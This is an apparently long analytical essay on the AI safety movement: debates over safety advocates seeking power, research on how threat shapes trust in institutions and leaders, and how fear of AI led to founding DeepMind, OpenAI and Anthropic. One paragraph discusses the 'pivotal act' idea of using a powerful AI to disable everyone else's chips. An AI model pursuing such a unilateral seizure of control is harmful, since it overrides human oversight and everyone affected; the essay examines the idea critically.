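Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes AI safety policy in Washington as a handful of advocacy groups dominated by one narrow school of tactics, and warns that new money will galvanise opponents if it flows too narrowly and visibly. The clearest harm he mentions came from the AI industry, whose high-profile spending led some candidates to stop commenting on AI altogether. So the resistance Ngo describes seems to be real, and safety advocates aren't the only ones who face it.

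In a later review, one reader rated Ngo's post zero. He accepted its facts, but thought that Ngo and many others had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue once American voters cared about it. The field needs voters to care to get laws passed, but the more they care, the more they will split along party lines. If he is right, more cooperative behaviour would have gained the field little. Another reader joked that Ngo would eventually have to write about society's defences against legitimacy, since people also criticise campaigns to persuade the public, and powerful actors refuse to join cooperative plans.

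### What readers objected to

The first version of the post didn't mention that Ngo worked at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than any advocacy group, that it would probably benefit if the safety field had less influence, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop his employer. One said his advice might be useful but should come with a disclosure, like advice from a tobacco company employee to people who worry about smoking. Ngo added a disclosure and noted that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. He had focused on the safety field because he thought everyone already knew this about companies.

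The omission weakened the argument, though his job doesn't make it wrong. The power a movement needs depends on how much its opponents have. If safety advocates gain some influence over OpenAI, power may become more evenly spread, but the definition counts only the advocates' gain.

Other readers doubted that there was a single community to accuse. One listed Yoshua Bengio, Erik Brynjolfsson and Dawn Song to show how varied the people interested in AI safety are. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that his group didn't belong in the same category as Open Philanthropy, which was barred from funding it. He had also tried to get the effective altruism community to shut down.

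Ngo replied that this was like an Episcopalian assuring an atheist that he had nothing to do with the Baptists. He proposed asking how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they support in common. Habryka has a fair case on the first question, and Ngo has one on the second, because most factions want more research into how models work and most want policymakers to take AI risk seriously. Ngo agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organisations in the field.

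I think the single label is still useful for predicting resistance, because a suspicious legislator won't study the feuds. Ngo has elsewhere described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, which would make it even harder for the legislator to tell the field from the companies. The label is much less useful for judging individuals. Most of the researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* were academics or students, and many probably don't lobby anyone.

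Ngo also replied that, in his experience, people often reason their way to power-seeking strategies more or less independently once they start to care about AI risk. If that is common, the pull toward power comes from the argument itself, and a newcomer could feel it without ever meeting the community.

The comparison with other movements remains a guess. A sceptic asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Mont Pelerin Society sought less power. Ngo answered that he had said "most other advocacy groups" and that nobody could be sure. Another reader wanted a rigorous comparison with the climate movement, but no one in the discussion offered one.

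Another objection was that the term "power-seeking" covers too much. One reader imagined Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to find a job in housing policy and is told that this is power-seeking. Most people would find that ridiculous. Ngo replied that a million grains of sand make a heap even though one grain doesn't, and that Alice would be seeking power if she took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. The reader also suspected him of switching between a bold claim, that gaining influence is bad, and a mild one, that some ways of gaining it have social costs. Ngo rejected both versions and said he meant that gaining power in general tends to provoke resistance. He thought people who believe they can avoid this by being clever are mostly fooling themselves, though he allowed that an individual with enough skill often can.

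That still seems too strong. Another reader mentioned the Gates Foundation, which has a great deal of money and still works with dozens of governments despite its critics. People evidently tolerate some kinds of power much better than others, and a movement would want to know which kinds.

The hardest objection came from someone more pessimistic than Ngo. He didn't expect competent officials or a respectable movement to help much, and thought success would need something closer to having "our" people in power. Ngo answered that pessimists feel they are responding proportionately to an extreme situation, but to him they seem biased towards overrating power. The pessimist said his own biases pushed him the other way. He found unconstrained power "both suspicious and icky", and would want any power the field gained to come with limits on its use.

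I don't think Ngo won this exchange. A bias may explain why someone holds a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. If a person gives cooperation a 1% chance of preventing catastrophe and control a 5% chance, she will choose control even though she expects it to fail. To change her mind, Ngo would have to show that resistance makes control less likely to work than she thinks, or that cooperation is more likely to work. He can still reasonably ask her to account for that resistance, but someone who feels personally responsible for the outcome may be the least inclined to do so.

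Readers also discussed an extreme case, the "pivotal act", in which somebody would use a safe and powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example was melting all the world's advanced computer chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, used to discuss the idea. Some readers thought MIRI had once meant to do something like this itself, while Habryka thought it had only described what others should do. Ngo replied that the world would react in much the same way whether so much power was used well or badly.

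### Activists who achieve the opposite

Ngo has since developed these ideas into a broader theory of why movements backfire. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) argued that the field had first worked out its ideas, then recruited people, and was now influencing the world on a large scale. At that scale its mistakes could do great harm, and he thought its members would need good character more than clever calculation. Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong regular, replied that "be virtuous" is too vague to act on.

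Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's goal. This can happen when people who care about a problem develop tools and ideas that others can use to make it worse. A system for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it, and since dangerous asteroids are so rare, Ngo thinks misuse might be the larger risk. He says early warnings about AI had this effect when they inspired people to found AI companies. Fear makes the mistake harder to notice, because the more strongly people feel that something must be done, the more they avoid imagining that their actions might do harm.

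*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that no special concept is needed, because activists take on hard problems and often lose, they sometimes make mistakes, and opportunists exploit any cause that becomes popular. It argues that a movement should be compared with whatever would have taken its place. For AI safety, the post suggests, that would have been a community of technological optimists who hardly noticed the danger. It also warns that people who took no part could use the word to feel superior to those who tried and failed. Ngo acknowledged this risk and said it should count against the concept if he failed to describe its mechanisms more precisely.

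By August 2026 Ngo had hardened his position. In *What just happened?*, part of his history of the field, he writes that the community has "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. But to show that the community has this tendency, he needs to know what would have happened without it, so the objection about replacements still applies.

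His evidence about motives is more direct, because some of it is about himself. He suspects that many people in the field want to pull a lever that feels important, and so favour arguments for doing it. They may feel a need to have an impact or fear wasting their potential, or they may like the money, prestige and proximity to power that come with big levers. He admits that this last motive was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. So a person can seek power for its rewards while sincerely describing it as a duty, although we can't tell from one confession how often this happens.

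Ngo now proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for many others in a similar position, and state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, so that everyone can see when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He also thinks they should be willing at times to move away from money, prestige or power. He suspects that many would first have to panic less about short timelines.

A researcher from a small group called ACS said such restraint had hurt the group. In early 2023 it discussed several ways to make language models more capable, and deliberately neither published nor pursued them. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, became well known because he had worked at OpenAI before he left and criticised it. Someone who had refused to join on principle would have been less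 likely to be noticed. On this account, even people who feel no special urgency would move towards power, because the field rewards it.

Others think Ngo's remedy is too inward-looking. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* argues that a flawed regulator has more effect on the world than a well-mannered blog post, and that the field should learn to work with money and politics while its thinkers keep their own standards. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* doubts that the field ever had enough power to be blamed for misusing it. The post suggests that if winning a dispute inside a company takes half the staff and only 5% agree with you, you should concentrate on recruiting. It concludes that preventing disaster would require far more political power than the field has. Ngo, by contrast, lists the attempt to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously as one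 of the mistakes the field keeps repeating.

### When survival overrides every other norm

Anna Salamon, who has advised people on how much of their lives to suspend in an emergency, has also asked which moral rules people suspend. In *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), she compares ethical rules of thumb to the standard patterns programmers use to keep large software manageable. Someone can buy tea without upsetting anyone else's plans because property rules already settle whose tea it is. Where such rules are missing, even well-meant actions conflict with what other people want and often backfire.

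Good rules can conflict, and societies handle this with what Salamon calls bridging heuristics. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save a life, and having a designated driver lets everyone get home without anyone drinking and driving. Salamon thinks there are too few such heuristics for AI. She would like people to accept that companies probably shouldn't build something if most experts think it has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. But she finds it hard to support this wholeheartedly, because it conflicts with other rules she values, such as resisting central control of technology, supporting progress, and not trying to run the universe.

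One response is to put survival first and set aside other rules that conflict with it. Salamon grants that this might sometimes be the best path, but she describes several harms, using the fear of totalitarianism as her example. A movement that can't properly care about freedom will make tyranny more likely than it needs to. People who hate tyranny will then fight the movement. They may also attack sound arguments about AI because they distrust where those arguments lead, which makes it harder for everyone to reach an honest, shared understanding of the risk. The movement's own members will have less energy for the work and think about it less well, because part of each of them disagrees with it. They may also lose the habit of respecting other people's freedom, even where respecting it has no downside.

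People who want power for other reasons may also use AI safety as a cover, and sincere advocates may mistake them for allies. Salamon reports that the field has already lost support because of this worry. The investor Peter Thiel fears that a totalitarian government could use existential risk as an excuse to seize power. Alexandros Marinos, who used to favour safety work like MIRI's, now opposes it partly because he thinks governments will use it to take powers they wanted anyway.

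*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* gives a small example of the damage to people's thinking. A safety researcher was fairly sure that the central technical problem would solve itself. When he told his friends, they asked whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. One per cent of an enormous stake is still large, but they didn't stop to discuss the news that their top priority might be a hundred times less important than they had thought.

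Salamon would like coalitions to have rules that limit what they support. A good free-speech organisation can defend someone's right to say something offensive without campaigning for what they said. Similarly, a movement to slow AI could agree in advance which government powers it would refuse to support, so that its members would know if someone was using its name to seek those powers.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, doubted that missing norms were the main obstacle. Countries agreed to act on cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after enormous and visible harm, although scientists had good arguments much earlier. He blamed ordinary disagreement about evidence, the lack of undeniable proof, and the difficulty democracies have in acting when a few companies profit from harm spread across everyone else. Salamon conceded that she shouldn't have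 expected a consensus, but thought that the case against AI conflicted with other moral rules in a way that the case against ozone-destroying chemicals never did.

Wei Dai's examples are good evidence that better norms wouldn't have produced early agreement. They aren't relevant to the harms Salamon lists, because a movement can lose its respect for freedom, or help the wrong people into power, whether or not it wins the argument.

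One commenter rejected rules of thumb because they sometimes fail, and a single failure with AI could kill everyone. Another answered that passwords fail too, and people are still better off with them. The first replied that nobody should build the technology at all without 100% certainty. That position is coherent, but making certain that nobody builds something requires a great deal of control over everyone who might.

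## Why threat can make powerful actors more attractive

So far the engineer has wanted power because she thinks it would help her prevent a catastrophe. But fear might also draw her to powerful organisations, even if she never considers what leverage they would give her. When events feel out of control, it may be comforting to be close to someone who seems to be in charge.

### Borrowed control

According to compensatory control theory, people need to see the world as orderly, and believing in their own control over it is one way to meet that need. When that belief weakens, they can rely more on something outside themselves, such as a god or a government. Friesen (2013), in *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, repeats an analogy that compares order to water in a glass, which people fill partly with personal control and top up from other sources when the level falls.

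An outside source of control can be reassuring even when it is unpleasant. Friesen describes an experiment in which people read two accounts of a degenerative disease. In one, the disease moved through five fixed stages, while in the other, the symptoms came in no fixed order but the outlook was more hopeful. After a task meant to lower their sense of control, 46% of people preferred the orderly version, compared with 18% of the other participants. If the theory is right, an AI company with a detailed plan for dangerous models might reassure the engineer even though she fears AI, and even if she thinks the plan is poor. She might turn to a government first, however, because *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* notes that people seem to favour sources of control that don't threaten them in other ways.

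The best-known test is *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008). Participants described a recent good event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. The study used only good events so that a bad mood couldn't explain the result. People who recalled an uncontrolled event then expressed more belief in a God who directs what happens in the world, but no more belief in a God who created it. In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them defend their political system more. Data from 67 countries also linked a weaker sense of personal control to more support for government control.

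The experiment on belief in God had only about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019) that a study of that size would detect the expected effect 12–17% of the time. Their preregistered replication, which Kay co-authored, had 829 participants. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrolled event averaged 2.55, slightly below the 2.76 of those who recalled a controlled one. The corresponding American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The data favoured no effect over the predicted one by about 5 to 1 in the Netherlands and 11 to 1 in the United States.

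The task also failed to make participants feel less in control of their lives, though they agreed that they'd had little control over the events they described. One American wrote about a neighbour who quietly paid for dinner, which seems unlikely to make anyone look for a higher power. So the replication leaves open what a real loss of control would do. It also didn't repeat the experiment on political systems, which is closer to the case of an employer. But it weakens many other studies, because they used similar memory tasks. Van Elk and Lodder had already run seven experiments with various ways of lowering people's sense of control, and found no support for any of them.

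Reviews have been more supportive of the theory. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* pooled 55 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between reduced control and seeking structure. Van Elk and Lodder corrected what looked like a coding error, adjusted for unpublished null results, and got 0.19. Reduced control accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much structure people seek by the first estimate, and between 3% and 4% by the second. Neither estimate means much if some of the pooled experiments didn't change participants' sense of control.

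One result partly replicated. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God. In a random pair of American participants, ignoring ties, the one who felt less control was the stronger believer about 57% of the time. The Dutch data showed no such link, and faith may itself lead people to think they have less control. Still, *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, a review by one of the replicators, counts the American result as support for the theory. If that is right, a long-standing sense of powerlessness would affect the engineer more than an alarming week of AI news.

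### Strong leaders in bad times

Researchers have also studied which leaders people want when they feel threatened. Dominant leaders get their way through force and intimidation, while prestigious leaders earn deference through knowledge and skill. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argue in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige* that economic uncertainty makes people feel less in control, and that they then turn to dominant leaders.

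On the day of the last US presidential debate of 2016, researchers asked 750 Americans how they would vote and matched the answers to poverty, unemployment and empty housing in each person's area. A separate group had rated Donald Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Hillary Clinton. People in worse-off areas were more likely to choose Trump over Clinton, even after the researchers adjusted for income and political leaning. They were also more likely to want neither candidate, with a coefficient almost as large (4.27, against 4.51 for Trump). In a second survey, of 1,403 people, those in worse-off areas said they wanted local leaders who were more dominant and less prestigious.

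The third study used answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries, collected over two decades. One question asked whether it would be good to have a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections. Each one-unit rise in the unemployment measure was associated with an increase of about 0.01 in support for such a leader, on a four-point scale. People's sense of lacking control accounted for about a fiftieth of that increase (0.0002). With so many respondents, an effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. A single survey question measures a sense of control poorly, which may have hidden part of the effect. But for the theory to explain the pattern, the poor measurement would have to have hidden nearly all of it.

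*When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* re-examined the question with 52,325 people from later years of the same survey, using their own hardships and worries instead of national unemployment. Worrying about losing a job and going without food or medicine each predicted support for a strong leader about as well as they predicted support for letting experts make the decisions. A sense of lacking control didn't reliably predict either. Hardship may make people want more leadership of any kind. This fits the engineer's situation better than the original claim does, since a frontier AI company probably looks to her more like a group of experts than a strongman.

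War has a clearer effect than unemployment. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues asked 5,008 people in 25 countries to choose leaders from pairs of faces, each pair showing a more and a less dominant-looking version of the same person (*Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*, 2025). The results broadly supported the idea that people prefer more dominant leaders when they imagine their country at war.

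A survey in Ukraine gives a better idea of how real danger affects what people want in a leader than asking them to imagine a war. In *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion. Half said what they would want in a leader right now, and the others said what they would want if peace had returned. The wartime group wanted more dominance, but only by 0.033 on a scale from zero to one. That group still rated competence (0.89) and warmth (0.70) above dominance (0.53).

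When the researchers questioned people again a month later, those who had become angrier wanted more dominance in a leader, while those who had become more afraid did not and cared slightly less about competence. *Non-political anger shifts political preferences towards stronger leaders* also links the preference to anger unrelated to politics. These findings fit poorly with the emotional explanation of why people join AI companies, which usually starts with fear. People who are angry about AI are often angry at the companies, and probably aren't applying to work for them.

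### Being near the most important problem

Only one of these lines of research covers job choice. Friesen asked 69 adults to recall an event they either had or hadn't controlled, and then to rate 20 jobs. Some of the jobs would tend to maintain differences between social groups, and others would reduce them. For example, one head of human resources promoted merit policies and another promoted employment equity. Each kind of job had high-status and low-status versions.

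People who recalled an event they couldn't control found the hierarchy-maintaining jobs more appealing, by about half a standard deviation, whether or not the jobs had high status. Participants overall slightly preferred high-status jobs, rating them 4.98 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale, and the memory task didn't change that. The experiment used the kind of task that later failed, and AI companies don't obviously maintain social hierarchies. But if the result is right, wanting order and wanting status are separate motives, and threat strengthens only the desire for order.

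The pull of status therefore needs its own explanation. Kakkar and Sivanathan describe prestige as respect that people freely give to those whose knowledge or skills they value. If you believe that AI could end humanity, you will probably value few kinds of knowledge more than an understanding of the most advanced models, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. Insiders therefore gain prestige as the problem seems more serious. An engineer who moved from advertising to an AI company may find that people at parties now ask her what she thinks will happen to humanity. She can enjoy this without being vain or afraid.

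The research Friesen reviews supports the claim that high rank satisfies a need for status and self-esteem, but it doesn't show that this need brings anyone into AI safety. Evidence for that comes from personal accounts, such as Ngo's admission that prestige and proximity to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He is probably right about himself, although people who have left an institution sometimes judge their old motives harshly.

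Status can also distort how people measure success. Invitations from a minister are easier to see than a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so it is tempting to count invitations. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her work is changing policy. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the minister would invite her back. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance, because she is interesting and it looks good to consult experts. A second invitation should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to only about 13%, though it will probably feel like much stronger evidence.

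Advocates who stay outside the companies can make the same mistake. ControlAI can count the British lawmakers who support its campaign, but it can't measure any resulting fall in the risk. Powerful people can also give recognition more easily than they can change their plans. A company that wanted to keep its critics friendly could invite them to see a model early and ask for their comments, without promising to act on them.

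### From voting and prayer to a job offer

None of these experiments sampled AI researchers, and most of them measured opinions that had no personal consequences for the participants. People can support a strong leader without ever meeting him, but taking a job means working for a particular manager every day and may mean moving house. In a study described in PsyPost's *Weird disconnect between gender stereotypes and leader preferences revealed by new psychology*, participants who rated imaginary leaders as bosses preferred the prestigious ones to the dominant ones. So even if the finding about strongmen is correct, it may be weak evidence about which employers people prefer.

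The kind of control is different too. Fear of AI is largely a fear that humanity will lose control, and few people ever had much personal say in how AI develops. Someone can expect the worst for humanity and still feel in control of her own life. Kakkar and Sivanathan's theory might still apply, though, because they expect it to hold for dangers that people could foresee and manage with enough effort, but not for random ones such as earthquakes. Since people build AI systems deliberately, AI risk seems to be the manageable kind.

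Threat can also push people towards protest. Group-based control theory, a rival account, proposes that people who feel powerless regain a sense of control by acting as members of a group that can get things done. *Agency Through the We* uses the theory to explain why people keep working on problems like climate change that no individual can solve. From three experiments in *Striving for group agency*, Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015) concluded that a threat to personal control makes such groups more attractive. A frontier AI company and a campaign to shut it down are both coherent groups with clear goals, so threat could draw people to either.

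Some of this research suggests that threatened people would choose the campaign. *To change, but not to preserve!* reports that threatened people conformed more to their group's norms when those norms favoured social change, but not when they favoured the status quo. In *Political change as group-based control*, participants who thought about lacking control were less willing to support Spain's main traditional opposition party than participants who thought about having it. The first group didn't differ reliably from a neutral group, though, so the feeling of having control may have produced the difference.

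Fritsche, who helped develop the group-based theory, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *'Not Me, but We'* that it is hard to know which account explains many of the older results. A person who feels powerless and defends her government might be relying on it, or she might be acting as a citizen. The engineer's decision to join a company is ambiguous in the same way. If she only needs to believe that somebody competent is in charge, she can stay in her current job and read the company's safety reports. If she needs to belong to a group, she has to join one, and her friends may largely determine which one.

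### Telling the motives apart

An engineer who joins a company for strategic reasons and one who joins for comfort may say the same things in an interview, but they will probably behave differently once the strategy stops working.

Suppose she starts out 30% confident that the company listens to people like her. If it does, it accepts half of her objections, and if it doesn't, it accepts none. After one rejection, her estimate should fall to about 18%, which could still justify staying. After five in a row, it should be about 1%. If influence was her only reason for joining, she should now leave or find another way to be useful. The emotional explanations predict that she will often stay, and she may find a new explanation of how she is helping. If she wanted a sense of order, she can still get it as long as the company seems to know what it is doing, and if she wanted status, she can still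 get it as long as people treat her as important.

Staying doesn't prove that she has such motives. She might need the salary, expect her replacement to be worse, or do research that is valuable whether or not managers listen to her. We could learn more by asking her before she starts what would make her leave, then seeing whether she leaves if it happens.

The strategic and compensatory explanations make opposite predictions about confidence. Someone looking for leverage must believe that her own actions can change the outcome, so people who feel more effective should be more likely to join. Compensatory control theory predicts that people who feel less in control will be more attracted to organisations that seem to have control, and that alarm by itself shouldn't be enough. In *On the belief in God*, an experiment with 47 people, anxiety increased belief in a controlling God only among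 those whose sense of control the researchers had also tried to lower. Patheos' *Out of control* (2009) pointed out that the result depended partly on unusually low belief among the calm members of that group, so it is weak support. The prediction is still useful, because a frightened engineer who feels capable would be accepting an offer for a different reason than one who feels helpless.

Compensatory control theory also predicts that misfortunes unrelated to AI will affect how people see institutions. If the engineer's flat floods, she has no strategic reason to think better of Anthropic, except that she may need money for repairs. But according to the theory, the flood might make any well-run institution look more attractive to her.

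Disorder inside a company should have the opposite effect. Another of Friesen's experiments, with 141 people, used a short passage describing hierarchies as places where employees jostle for power and don't know their roles. The passage made hierarchy less appealing to people who had recalled an event they couldn't control. *God or country* reports a similar shift between institutions, with people believing more in a controlling God when a government looks unstable. So a boardroom crisis should send people seeking comfort to a calmer company or a government institute, even if the first company remains just as powerful. A strategist, however, might see the crisis as the best chance in years to change something.

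The status explanation makes a simpler prediction. Suppose the engineer is offered two posts with equal influence, but she can never mention one of them in public. A strategist should have no preference, unless public recognition would bring her more influence later. Someone who wants to be near an important problem partly so that other people will know she is there should prefer the post she can talk about, and might even accept less influence to get it.

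## How fear of AI helped to found the companies that build it

The companies the engineer might join exist partly because people with her worries started them. Founders are useful for testing the claim about urgency because they leave better records than most employees. Some founders have testified under oath, lawyers have published their emails, and in 2026 one company had to describe itself to investors. But there are only a few founders and many knew each other, so we can't use their history to estimate how often alarm about AI leads people to build it.

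### Each one safer than the last

In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk asks Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, why people who fear AI keep building it. Mallaby begins with DeepMind, founded in 2010. Its two scientific founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on AI safety. Legg kept raising the subject at work. TIME reported in 2023 that he would talk to job applicants about how soon general AI might arrive and what risks it could pose, partly to see how they reacted.

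The lecture is weaker evidence than it sounds. Few people took human-level AI seriously at the time, so those who feared it and those who were eager to build it probably went to the same talks. Fear also doesn't explain much about how DeepMind got its money. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, says Peter Thiel invested in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian, and stopped in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and in 2014 he gave up a good deal of control by selling the company to Google.

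In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, with whom he later co-founded OpenAI. Altman wrote that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a small lab to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

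At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Elon Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of sour grapes. The jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle which account is right or whether OpenAI broke a promise to remain a nonprofit.

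The emails are better evidence than testimony given eleven years later by a man seeking more than $150 billion. But Altman was writing to a rich potential backer known to fear AI, so he had a reason to emphasise safety even if he wasn't worried himself.

Much of the fear in the emails is about a rival, DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with its philosophy won. He thought it probably had a more than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people at almost any cost, work urgently, and have something significant to show in six to nine months. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that the existing team could produce a respectable result in that time, but that a field-changing one would take longer.

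Musk's emails are probably the clearest example in these records of alarm leading to haste. But the best evidence of distorted judgment is a letter that Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017. The four had been negotiating a for-profit company that Musk would control at first. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been careless about what that control could mean for the world. They said they had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing the other two as partners, and had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do most things a person can do) was truly his primary motivation.

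Two people had reconsidered what they were about to do and found that it didn't match their values. This comes close to the definition of distortion, but they blamed money and the fear of damaging a relationship, not urgency about AI. Worry about AI helped them to stop, because they realised they were giving one man a path to the "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI was meant to prevent. Musk ended the discussions that day and left the board in February 2018.

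Anthropic grew out of a disagreement within OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), its seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI to build a company that put safety more clearly first. Musk later started xAI, although he had been talking about existential risk from AI since at least 2012. Mallaby describes OpenAI's wish to be safer than DeepMind as "a competitive safety thing", and tells Mounk that each of these labs began with the idea of being safer.

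Fear of AI doesn't reliably lead people to found frontier companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began with the aim of building AGI, turned towards making it safe, and never became a frontier company.

### The case for going first

The founders argue that, whatever they do, somebody will build very powerful AI, and that some builders would be more careful than others. They conclude that careful people should build it first, or at least stay close enough to the front to influence everyone else.

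William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years, defines a race in much the same way. Alice is racing Bob when she does something that would otherwise be bad for the world, because it makes her more likely to win and she thinks it would be better if she won than if he did. By this definition, she can be in a race even if she thinks her speed has no effect on Bob's.

If a new company does speed up the race, the argument for founding it may fail even when the founder is right that she would be more careful. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing companies would cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, that a careful newcomer would cause one with probability 10% if it won, and that it has a one in four chance of winning. Its entry would then lower the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk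 by three points whoever wins, the newcomer has made the world slightly more dangerous. Even if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, how soon and how hastily they do so can still change.

The argument also gets weaker each time someone uses it. A second careful newcomer competes partly with the first, so it has less to gain by winning, but it still adds to the hurry. Each team has to judge its own carefulness, and if four companies each believe they are the safest, at least three of them are wrong.

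Teams that overrate themselves are also the most likely to start a company. If ten groups should all stay out, but each has a 10% chance of overrating itself enough to start one, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It could produce a series of companies founded in the name of safety even if most people with the same fears rightly decided not to found one.

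Early in OpenAI's history, in January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk, one of its founders, that giving AI research away could increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, but that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

Saunders thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a rival who has become less dangerous. OpenAI published one such condition in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Saunders considered the promise mostly unrealistic. To keep it, OpenAI would have to admit that a rival was ahead and trustworthy, which is difficult for a company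 founded because its founders didn't trust the leader of the race at the time.

### The price of staying in front

A group that wants to stay at the front of the field has to spend roughly what its rivals spend. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of much more than $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google or Facebook. They settled on $1 billion. By July 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and more than eight times as many processors. He guessed the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

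Donors were unlikely to give that much. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars. In September 2017 he reported that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, disliked the for-profit idea and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, about a hundredth of Sutskever's figure. So a funder who was worried about AI may have tried to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, but with far too little money.

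In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure compared with Google. Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, added that a lab that published its research but couldn't compete might be helping Google for free. He suggested using Tesla as a "cash cow". Brockman wanted OpenAI to keep the moral high ground by trying its best to remain a nonprofit, and said the lab wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. By March Altman was designing an investment that would pay companies up to fifty times what they put in.

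DeepMind's founders got their money by selling to Google, and Hassabis attached conditions meant to prevent misuse by the military. If Alex Turner's account is right, those conditions didn't last. Turner, who has since resigned, says that Google later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially anything, including autonomous weapons, and that he tried and failed to prevent it.

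Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each and raising $81 billion, the most of any IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). These figures imply that Anthropic sold a stake of only about 5%.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that such warnings were brief and that the company tried to sound as normal as it could. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI systems to improve AI.

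Huamani describes Anthropic as under pressure from shareholders to make profits from a technology its leaders have called an existential threat. The company's spending commitments may be a greater source of pressure. Mowshowitz explains that the founders can largely keep control through a special class of share, but the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It has to keep selling AI to pay for this, whoever controls the shareholder vote. The commitment is about eighty times what Sutskever once thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

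In a television interview on the day of the flotation, Huamani reports, Amodei called the conflict one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI developers to a driver who is used to 60 miles an hour and can suddenly do 200. He said Anthropic might go at only 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models in the right way.

Hassabis also criticized the race in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), saying that competition makes powerful AI harder to keep safe. By June 2026 he was worrying about a "race to the bottom" in what he called "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He is presumably sincere, but he leads one of the companies in the race and would have trouble leaving it without giving up the influence that was supposed to justify taking part.

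### What the companies can say for themselves

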